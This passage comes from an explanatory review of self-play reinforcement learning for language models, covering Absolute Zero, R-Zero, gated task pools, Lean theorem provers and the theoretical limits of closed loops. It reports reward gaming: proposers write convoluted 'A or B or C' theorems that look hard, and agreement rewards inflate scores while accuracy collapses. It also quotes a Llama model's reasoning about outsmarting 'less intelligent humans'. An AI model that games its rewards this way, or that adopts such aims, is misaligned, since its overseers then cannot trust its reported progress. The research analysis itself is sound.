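A task enters the training pool only if its program runs without an error, uses no packages from a list of potentially harmful ones, and gives the same output on two runs. Running a program twice takes little compute but doesn't catch every program whose output varies. A program that returns one result 90% of the time and another result the other 10% has an 82% chance of passing.

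Zhao and colleagues started the pool with a single example, a function that returns its own input. Before writing a new task, the proposer sees a few earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. Its reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. Under the proposer's reward formula, the proposer earns the most for the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe tasks of moderate difficulty as earning the most. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns the proposer 0.875 and a task solved four times earns 0.5.

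| Starting model | Code benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its advantage over ordinary training was smaller. Absolute Zero raised the plain 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to an average of 46.8, compared with 46.7 for the developer's own instruction-trained version. It did so without a set of human-written problems, as it was designed to do.

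The proposer's reward contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver and only prompted the proposer, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered it more, to 43.8, and training on deduction alone lowered it to 43.3.

Running the program checks the answers but not the reasoning that leads to them. The Llama version sometimes produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

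### R-Zero and answers by vote

Most questions do not come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics questions and takes the answers from a vote. Its proposer, called the challenger, and its solver start as copies of one model and train in turns. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. In training, an attempt earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

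If p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when exactly half the answers match. From 8,000 candidate questions, the system then keeps those on which between three and seven answers match.

Suppose that of ten answers to a question, five are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, and the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1. If the right answer is 15, training rewards the solver for answering 12. The proposer's reward therefore encourages it to write questions that split the vote, and their labels are less reliable than those of questions with near-unanimous answers.

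Huang and colleagues checked the labels on 200 questions from each of the first three iterations against answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

| Questions from | Labels that matched GPT-4o | Score of the solver from the first iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First iteration | 79% | 59% |
| Second iteration | 69% | 53% |
| Third iteration | 63% | 47% |

A fixed solver's score fell, which shows that the questions were getting harder. As they got harder, the vote became less reliable. The analysis treats GPT-4o's answers as always correct, so some apparent label errors may be GPT-4o's mistakes.

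On public mathematics benchmarks, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three iterations, then dropped to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first iteration. Huang and colleagues call the declining quality of the labels a potential bottleneck. Both models still finished above their starting scores, and the decline may not be general. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-generated training to models that read images, reports that average accuracy was still rising at the fifth iteration.

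In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on mathematics by 3.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.0 with an 8-billion-parameter one. R-Zero had trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison cannot show which source of answers is better. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero "ungrounded" and Absolute Zero "grounded". Its method keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the proposer a few human-written questions as examples and trains the solver on both human-written and model-written questions.

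### Why this is not a zero-sum game

Both proposers earn reward for making tasks difficult, so the loop resembles a zero-sum game. The table compares their rewards with those in a strictly zero-sum game when the solver makes ten attempts at a task. For R-Zero, an attempt counts as a success if its answer matches the majority vote, so at least one attempt always succeeds.

| Successful attempts out of ten | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
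|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer in a strict contest | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Proposer in Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Proposer in R-Zero | – | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

In a strict contest, the proposer's best move is to set an impossible task, like the sealed maze described earlier. Absolute Zero changes the reward only for tasks that the solver never solves. Apart from penalties for wrong answers, the two roles' rewards still add up to 1 on every other task, but they add up to 0 on an impossible one. Neither role gains from an impossible task, and they compete over all the others. In R-Zero their interests overlap further, because both earn more when agreement among the solver's answers rises from three in ten to five in ten.

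The minimax guarantee therefore does not apply, and even if it did, it would be less useful here than in Go. Being unbeatable is the whole aim of Go, but a solver that can handle every task its proposer writes is useful only if those tasks resemble the ones people care about. Neither the proposer's reward nor the solver's measures that resemblance.

In Absolute Zero, the proposer and solver also share one network, and training adjusts it to increase a weighted sum of their rewards. An update that improves solving can make proposing worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of interference may be why training the proposer helped so little.

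### Testing the gate and the reward separately

Absolute Zero both filters its tasks and checks its answers with a program, so its results do not show which of the two keeps training stable. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Survive or Collapse*. Their 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and learned to predict their output. A filter on tasks entering the training pool, called the data gate, admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every response the system could parse entered the pool.

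They also varied both rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

Python has complications that might cause a collapse by themselves, so the researchers repeated everything on a matching task in a small language with 15 operators and two integer variables. The model has no earlier experience of this language, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer.

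| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
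| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

On Python, the solver learned in every run with the gate, while its accuracy fell almost to zero in every run without it. In the most striking gated run, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to 0.67 even though neither reward used the true output. The gate ensured that each program had a definite answer but gave the solver no feedback on whether its own answers were right.

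Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tested, and that no reward is enough without it. The conclusion that the gate is enough rests on three combinations. They did not run the last of the eight possible combinations, which has the gate on, a proposer that uses claimed outputs and a solver that uses true ones, but the results from similar combinations make a collapse unlikely.

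*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similarly large effect from filtering in a different set-up, where a model creates labels for longer problems by combining its answers to shorter ones. The labels for addition stayed more than 96% accurate in every round with a filter, but their accuracy fell from 38.0% to 3.2% without one. R-Zero's rule of keeping questions with three to seven matching answers is a weaker filter, because it does not check whether a question makes sense. Even so, removing it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning from 31.2 to 26.7.

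### Why a deterministic interpreter acts as a gate

Without the gate, the solver failed on Python too, even though rewarding only the true output should have protected it from its own mistakes. Pu and colleagues found that the pool filled up with programs whose output can change between runs. For example, a program that puts some words in a set and returns the first one can return a different word each time. Only one of those words is recorded as the correct output, so a solver that works through the program perfectly will still be marked wrong much of the time, and the reward stops depending on skill as such programs accumulate.

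This cannot happen on the twin task. Its interpreter always returns the same whole number for the same expression and input, so the true-output reward stays meaningful whatever the proposer writes. The environment itself excludes the tasks that an explicit gate would otherwise have to catch. The two solvers with that reward did not collapse, and finished at 0.50 and 0.58, close to where they started.

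The interpreter gives no such protection to solvers rewarded for agreement, because their reward does not depend on its output. These solvers ended at 0.38 and 0.18, well below their starting point.

### Sixteen attempts that share one wrong answer

Pu and colleagues reward agreement within groups of 16 attempts at the same task. If k attempts give the same answer, each of those k earns k/16. If all 16 give the same wrong answer, each earns the highest possible reward, 1.

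If 15 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, and each attempt is rewarded by the share of attempts that agree with it, each wrong answer receives a reward of 15/16 = 0.94 and the right one receives 1/16 = 0.06. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average, 0.88, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.21. Each wrong answer then has a score of +0.26 and the right one has −3.87, so the update makes the right answer less likely. Rewarding attempts for matching the true output would instead give each wrong answer −0.26 and the right one +3.87.

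Once all 16 attempts agree, the group gives no training signal. Switching to the true-output reward at that point would not help on this task, since all 16 would get a reward of 0.

The agreement reward strengthens the most common answer, which may well be right. If four of sixteen attempts are right and the other twelve each make a different mistake, the right answer earns 4/16 and each mistake earns 1/16. Agreement probably worked with the gate on because correct reasoning about a program with a definite output always gives that output, while mistakes tend to differ. Without a definite output, correct reasoning can lead to different answers, and a stock answer can become the most common one.

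Pu and colleagues track the problem by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. On Python without the gate, the difference reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so a designer who looked only at the reward would have seen nearly perfect training in runs that had collapsed. With the gate and a proposer that used its own claimed outputs, the difference stayed near zero.

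### Why access to the truth sped up the collapse

Training collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used true outputs, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, which are the ones the solver learns to agree on most quickly. The true outputs never enter the solver's reward, so they cannot steer the solver towards right answers.

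A second reason may lie in their formula for the proposer's reward, which is 1 minus the solver's true accuracy. In the collapsed state, where all the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer, both roles receive the maximum reward of 1. A proposer scored against its own claims can get the same reward by claiming a false output, so it has less need to look for tasks that the solver really gets wrong.

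The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the evidence for the gate. It comes from one pair of Python runs that ended at nearly the same value, 0.002 and 0.007. On the twin task, the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. With the gate on, the same two rewards gave an accuracy of 0.67, so a proposer that knows the truth does no harm by itself.

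### What happened as the gate leaked

In practice, a gate will make some mistakes. Pu and colleagues simulated these by admitting, with probability ε, each task that failed the check. They used the agreement reward and the proposer that relies on its own claims.

When ε was 0.05, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 when ε was 0.20, but collapsed to 0.004 when ε was 0.40. A broader average that included other kinds of coding task did not show this collapse. It was 0.329 when ε was 0.40, compared with 0.313 before training, and fell below its starting level only when ε reached 0.70.

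These thresholds are stricter than theory for a fixed set of tasks suggests. *Rate or Fate?*, the analysis of learning speed mentioned earlier, found that training with an unreliable checker still makes progress as long as the checker is better than chance. A leaky gate with ε below 1 meets that condition. Pu and colleagues argue that self-play is more fragile because admitted tasks also influence what the proposer writes next, so one bad task leads to others. The comparison is loose because the theory covers errors in marking answers, not errors in admitting tasks.

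Another run kept the gate strict for the first 150 steps and then set ε to 0.05. By step 450, its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run that stayed strict. Oddly, this is also much lower than the 0.668 from the run that had the same leak from the start. Chance differences between runs may therefore be large, so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Learning eventually stalled even with a strict gate. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mostly because they no longer matched the solver's level. In the run with true-output rewards for both roles, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks arrived, more slowly until about step 440 while the solver practised old ones, and then levelled off. Admitting more invalid programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

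### Theorems that are hard but useless

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies self-play when validity is not in doubt. The model proves theorems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Each statement in Lean has one exact meaning, and the compiler checks every step of a proof and either accepts or rejects it.

The goal was to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. The researchers started from a large public collection that software had translated into Lean. They removed problems that existing provers solved easily and any that a prover could disprove, then sampled 5,000 of the rest. GPT-5 mini identified problems that looked impossible because of translation errors, and removing these left 3,323.

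In each round, the proposer, which Bailey and colleagues call the conjecturer, writes a simpler statement for each unsolved problem that might help to prove it. The solver attempts each original problem and each new statement eight times. If it proves a new statement in a share s of the attempts, the proposer earns a reward of 1 − s, or zero if no attempt succeeds or the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

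With only this reward, the proposer eventually began to write convoluted theorems, with conclusions nearly ten times the normal length. More than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. Such a theorem is true if any one of its parts is true. The solver may fail several times before it finds a part it can prove, so the theorem can look suitably hard without requiring any new mathematics.

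The change was easy to miss because the proposer was producing many more statements that the solver could train on. Those extra statements did not help the solver with the original problems.

### A third role to score the tasks

Bailey and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a "guide", another copy of the starting model, which reads each new statement beside the problem it is meant to help with. The guide gives three marks:

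- **Relevance**, from 0 for a trivial and unrelated statement to 5 for one that would make the original problem much easier.
- **Complexity of the conclusion**, from 0 for a single clear claim to 4 for many unrelated alternatives.
- **Redundancy**, which is 1 if the statement includes assumptions that its proof does not need, and 0 otherwise.

A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the guide's score zero. Otherwise the score is

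relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

or zero if that is negative. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by its reward for difficulty. Take a statement with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions, which the solver proves in two of eight attempts. The guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the proposer earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. If the same statement had a complexity of 3, the proposer would earn nothing.

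Bailey and colleagues supplied these criteria themselves. They carried out a long test run, read the problems it generated and changed the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the starting model gave its marks in a usable format only 54.7% of the time. The instructions specifically penalise a conclusion made up of several unrelated alternatives, so the low number of "or" statements in the final run shows that the guide applied this rule, not that a model would have discovered it. EURISKO relied on its user in a similar way.

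### What each part contributed

Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of problems solved over time to estimate where each method would level off. The estimated ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was about 7% above that of plain reinforcement learning on the same problems. Random changes to the data moved the estimates by about 1.1%, so the difference is unlikely to come from the fitting alone.

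| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% of the problems |
| Without the guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Untrained proposer | Worse than without the guide, better than plain reinforcement learning |
| Proposer not shown the unsolved problems, and no guide | No better than plain reinforcement learning |
| Solver trained with an algorithm that quickly made its answers uniform | No better than that algorithm without self-play |

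Showing the proposer the unsolved problems made more difference than the guide did. A proposer that wrote theorems on any subject produced plenty of difficult ones, but practising on them did not improve results on the target problems. The guide's 1.6-point advantage is close to the uncertainty of the estimates, although the version with the guide was ahead throughout the actual training.

The untrained proposer wrote useful statements at first, but the solver soon mastered everything the proposer tended to write. The experiment with uniform answers failed because a solver that answers a problem in nearly the same way every time either always solves it or never does, and the proposer gets no reward in either case.

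Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of those, though it had 8 million attempts. It also tended to train on more of the statements written for a problem as it came closer to solving that problem. This could be because training on those statements helped it solve the problem, but a solver improving for other reasons might show the same pattern.

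After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had only four attempts at each. The smaller model averaged about 1,900 attempts per original problem, counting those at the practice statements, and learned from its successes throughout. Every problem it solved at any point counted. The result shows that a small model can make up for its size with a great deal of practice on a particular set of problems, but not that it is better than the larger model at proving new ones.

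### Bad tasks or badly paid proposers

Pu and colleagues trace failure to the tasks that enter the pool, while Bailey and colleagues trace it to what the proposer is rewarded for. Neither group's remedy would fix the problem the other found. Any test for a definite answer would accept a theorem with ten unrelated alternatives and a valid proof. A guide that scores relevance and elegance would not detect that a neat Python program gives a different output on every run.

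The two sets of results are more consistent with each other than the explanations for them suggest. Lean has the same role as the interpreter in the twin task, so all of Bailey and colleagues' runs had the equivalent of a strict gate. Without the guide, their proposer degenerated, but the solver still did better than plain reinforcement learning, as one would expect from Pu and colleagues' findings. Pu and colleagues' gated runs were stable but then ran out of suitable tasks, the problem Bailey and colleagues set out to solve.

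Pu and colleagues argue that work on better rewards treats a symptom, and that filtering the data is what matters. Their experiments support this for collapse but not for progress after training has become stable, where Bailey and colleagues improved results by changing what the proposer saw and how it was rewarded. Li and colleagues find the same imbalance in research on environments generally, where methods for checking that tasks are correct are well established but methods for checking their diversity, complexity and realism have been studied much less.

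Differences in training length probably explain some of the disagreement about how much the proposer matters. Absolute Zero scored only 1.4 points lower when its proposer was left untrained. In Bailey and colleagues' much longer run, an untrained proposer eventually produced nothing new.

Pu and colleagues point out that a gate and a guide could be used together, since the gate filters tasks and the guide changes the proposer's reward. Neither team tried the combination on Python, where a long run would need protection against both ambiguous programs and pointless ones.

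## How far a closed loop can go beyond the starting model

A strict gate and a well-designed reward can keep a model's exercises valid and useful, but the exercises still come from the model. There are two arguments that such a loop cannot take a model far beyond its starting point. The first is that training only raises the probability of answers the model could already produce. The second is that a closed system cannot create information.

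### Better with one attempt, worse with two hundred

The evidence for the claim about likelier answers relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows roughly what share of the problems a model can solve at all, if someone samples and checks k answers to each.

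Training can raise one and lower the other, as in this made-up case with two problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@200 | 99% | 59% |

The trained model is ahead with up to six attempts and behind with seven or more. Its success rate on problem B can fall like this because a group of eight attempts at B contains no correct answer 85% of the time, and such a group gives no training signal. The success rate on B then depends mostly on what the model learns from other problems. If those favour one style of solution and B needs another, the model solves B less often.

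In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on human-written problems whose answers a program could check. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

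A model given many attempts is also more likely to guess a correct number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the base model had solved. At least one answer had sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions in a set of school problems and for five of six from a harder competition, so lucky guesses explain little of the result.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the same test on self-play, comparing Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models with their base models. Self-play again helped when k was small. The base models did better when k was large, but not by a statistically significant margin. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of self-written tasks preserves more of the base model's range than ordinary training does.

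So the paper's evidence on self-play doesn't fully support its conclusion that the base model bounds what self-play can reach. The curves show no sign that Absolute Zero expanded the range of problems its models could solve, but they don't establish that it narrowed that range either.

### Zero probability and very small probability

Chae and colleagues also give a formal argument. Let π_t(y | x) be the probability that the model answers problem x with y after t updates. Training on the model's own attempts changes it to

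π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · w_t(y, x) / Z_t(x),

where the weight w_t is larger for answers that did well, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever its weight. The answers with a probability above 0 are called the model's support, and this kind of update can never enlarge it. If the support contains no correct answer to a problem, the model will never solve that problem.

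The algebra is correct, but its condition almost never holds. A language model uses a function called the softmax to turn its scores for the next token (a word or part of one) into probabilities, which are all above zero. Every answer of finite length therefore has a nonzero probability, unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Invisible Leash*, the paper from which Chae and colleagues took the argument. Chae and colleagues cite a version subtitled "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" (RLVR is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards), but the revised subtitle says "May or May Not".

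In its strict version, the limit is that a closed loop can only produce behaviour to which the starting model already gives some probability. AlphaZero shows that this rules out little. Its first network chose moves more or less at random, so every legal move had some probability, and so did every game AlphaZero later played.

The real barrier is the number of samples needed to find a correct answer. An answer with a probability of one in a million takes about a million attempts, and one with a probability of one in 10³⁰ will in practice never turn up. A second version of Chae and colleagues' argument covers answers whose probability under the base model is below a small threshold. Because training algorithms limit the size of each update, one step can multiply the total probability of these answers by at most a constant, C. They conclude that the total stays negligible.

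Limiting how much each update can change an answer's probability does not prevent large changes over many updates. If one update could multiply a probability by at most 1.2, a probability of one in a million could still grow to one half in 72 updates. Rare answers stay rare because training cannot reward an answer until it has appeared at least once.

Even this obstacle is weaker than the formula suggests, because the formula treats each problem separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, so the whole proof succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Ten-step proofs succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on those raises the success rate per step to 95%, the 100-step proof will succeed about once in 170 attempts, even though no earlier attempt at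 it had earned a reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) likewise argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build reasoning paths that the base model lacked.

### Counting problems gained and lost

To test whether this happens in practice, Wu and colleagues gave base models and their trained versions the same questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. One of the trained models was ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was trained with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning.

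| Of 3,404 questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Both models solved | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved | 48 |
| Only the base model solved | 175 |
| Neither solved | 793 |

Total losses outnumbered total gains for every model tested. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain a ratio of losses to gains of more than three to one.

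The same tests show why people train models this way. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the earlier version of ProRL was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model. This is a large improvement for anyone who wants one good answer, although both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts, so training does sometimes extend the range of problems a model can solve.

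The losses also depend on the training method. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model imitates worked solutions, using the same base model and problems for both. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised training with one attempt per problem (41% against 36%) but lower with 256 attempts (55% against 67%).

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined imitation of a teacher model with reinforcement learning in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of the student model's ability, then picked ten problems that it solved in a little over 32 attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. The student learned to imitate the teacher's worked solutions to these twenty problems, then went through ordinary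 reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than that of the base models. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

This is good evidence that the limit can move, but the loop was not closed, because about 60 worked solutions came from outside. They were chosen for cases where the model's own attempts gave no signal. Yue and colleagues likewise found that learning from a stronger teacher extended what a model could solve. Without a teacher's proofs, Self-Guided Self-Play still went beyond ordinary training, but people had chosen its target problems and the criteria for good practice statements.

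### Whether a closed system can create information

The argument from information theory rests on the data-processing inequality. Let X be something unknown, let Y be data that depends on X, and let Z be anything computed from Y alone, with or without random choices. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In a closed loop, Y is the starting model and Z is everything it later writes and learns. However long the loop runs, Z cannot reveal more about X than the starting model did.

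A closed loop cannot supply facts about the world that the starting model lacks. For example, if the model's weights contain no information about the result of last night's election, the model cannot learn the result by questioning itself.

Facts that follow from known rules are different. The rules of chess already determine whether White can force a win from a given position. An observer who knows the rules and has unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about the answer, so there is no information left to gain in this sense, and the inequality holds trivially, with zero on both sides. It therefore does not stop a closed loop from learning chess or from proving whatever follows from a set of axioms.

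*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the puzzle of how AlphaZero's rules and training algorithm, which have short descriptions, can produce a large network that plays better than any person. By the measures of classical information theory, the network contains almost nothing that was not in those descriptions. Finzi and colleagues argue that these measures assume an observer with unlimited computation. A real learner can't work out all the consequences of the rules, so computing some of them gives it structure it could not have found otherwise.

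Conway's Game of Life, one of their examples, has a few simple rules that switch cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power would run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning that certain shapes recur and travel across the grid in predictable ways, although the rules contain nothing about shapes.

Their measure of this structure is called epiplexity. To describe some data briefly, a learner can use a model, P, plus whatever extra detail the model fails to predict. The total length is

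|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model and the second term is the average length of the unpredicted detail in the data X. Epiplexity is the length of the model that makes this total as short as possible within a fixed computing budget. The second term is then what still looks random to that learner.

| Data | Epiplexity | What still looks random |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive code | Low | Little |
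| Randomly generated passwords | Low | Nearly everything |
| The inner workings of an algorithm | High | Some details |

A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data and measure the area between its error curve and its final error. The error hardly falls on random passwords and falls at once on repetitive code, so both areas are small. A long, gradual fall means the network kept learning structure.

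Finzi and colleagues stress that this measures how much structure a learner extracts, and that the structure may be irrelevant to any particular task. Their argument removes the objection that a closed loop cannot produce anything new to learn, but a given loop may still fail to do so.

### Measuring what self-play leaves to learn

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to Absolute Zero. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for nine iterations and estimated the epiplexity of the tasks it wrote in each iteration. The table shows every second iteration, with epiplexity in thousands of bits.

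| Iteration | Induction: solver's reward | Induction: epiplexity | Abduction: solver's reward | Abduction: epiplexity | Deduction: solver's reward | Deduction: epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 76 | 0.15 | 49 | −0.04 | 146 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 459 | 0.73 | 49 | 0.24 | 149 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 77 | 0.85 | 50 | 0.27 | 45 |
| 7 | −0.19 | 462 | 0.88 | 181 | 0.33 | 152 |
| 9 | −0.15 | 474 | 0.94 | 49 | 0.32 | 160 |

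The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, while epiplexity fluctuated without a steady increase. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward can keep rising even after a loop has stopped producing new structure.

The jumps may partly result from how epiplexity is estimated. For induction, all nine values lie close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits, and the other two tasks also split into a low group and a high one. The method trains a network on the tasks for several passes and takes the estimate from the pass with the shortest total description. Since the estimate grows with every pass, a small change in the data could move the choice to an adjacent pass and multiply the result. The table is therefore better evidence that epiplexity did not steadily increase than that the tasks changed so sharply. Liu and colleagues also note that few researchers have validated the measure yet.

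They propose three conditions for a loop that keeps improving:

- **Asymmetry.** Writing and checking tasks must be easier than solving them, so that a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The solver's gains must then feed back into the other two roles.
- **Growing capacity.** The model needs more parameters or more time to reason as its tasks become richer. Otherwise new structure looks like noise to it.
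- **Active search for information.** The proposer should look for outside material that suits the solver's current weaknesses, instead of drawing on a fixed collection.

Liu and colleagues call these designs necessary but do not train a system that has all three. AlphaZero is a counterexample if the claim covers all self-play, since it became superhuman with a network of fixed size and no outside input except the rules. The claim is more plausible for language models, whose tasks have no single way to judge success and depend on facts as well as rules.

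### When proved theorems multiply

Mathematics should suit a closed loop best, because the axioms determine what can be proved and a program can check the proofs. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that, under five assumptions, the number of theorems a self-play system can prove may grow exponentially.

They picture all theorems as points in a graph. A line joins two theorems only if every prover of the kind in question succeeds about equally often on both. In each round, the system takes theorems it has already proved, moves from each to a random neighbour, samples proofs until the checker accepts one, and trains on the results. The assumptions are as follows:

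1. The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Training on a collection of proved theorems gives a prover that succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share, ε, of that collection.
3. A prover's success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The system can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected. For every finite group of theorems, the number of line-ends at its members is at most κ times the number of lines that lead out of the group.

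A prover with a success rate of p on one theorem therefore has at least p/2 on its neighbours, which is high enough to find their proofs by sampling. Theorems that the starting model had practically no chance of proving come within reach one neighbour at a time. After t rounds, the number of theorems that the prover can reliably prove is at least a constant times

[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t).

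Suppose the graph is an endless tree in which every theorem has three neighbours, so κ can be 3. If ε is 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% a round, or 12,000-fold in 100 rounds. If ε is 6%, the formula no longer guarantees any growth.

Connectivity matters just as much. If the theorems form a single chain, a block of any length has only two lines leading out, so no value of κ works. The system can add theorems only at the block's two ends.

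Chen and Li illustrate neighbours with the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent z for which gᶻ equals a given h. Multiplying h by g raises the answer by 1, so a prover that can solve one instance can easily solve the next. But these instances form a finite ring, which violates the fifth assumption. In cryptography, the ring can be too large to go round one step at a time in practice.

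The theorem probably depends most on the second assumption, which lets the same kind of prover learn any collection of proved theorems equally well from a fixed number of examples, even as the total grows without limit. A network of fixed size would eventually run out of capacity, which is the concern behind Liu and colleagues' condition on capacity. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which self-play would not stall, but it does not show that real provers meet them.

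A larger number of theorems also doesn't mean a wider range of ideas. Endless variations on one arithmetic problem would satisfy the theorem, much as Self-Guided Self-Play's proposer drifted towards convoluted statements before it had a guide. Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the unproved theorems that lie within a few steps of a proved one. For example, if two provers have each proved six theorems, the one whose theorems lie in two separate clusters has more unproved theorems nearby. Their improved conjecturer chooses neighbours that spread out in this way.

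### SPICE: questions from documents

A loop needs an outside source for facts that no rules determine. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer the passage contains. The solver is the same model but doesn't see the passage. It makes eight attempts at the question, and a program compares each with the proposer's answer.

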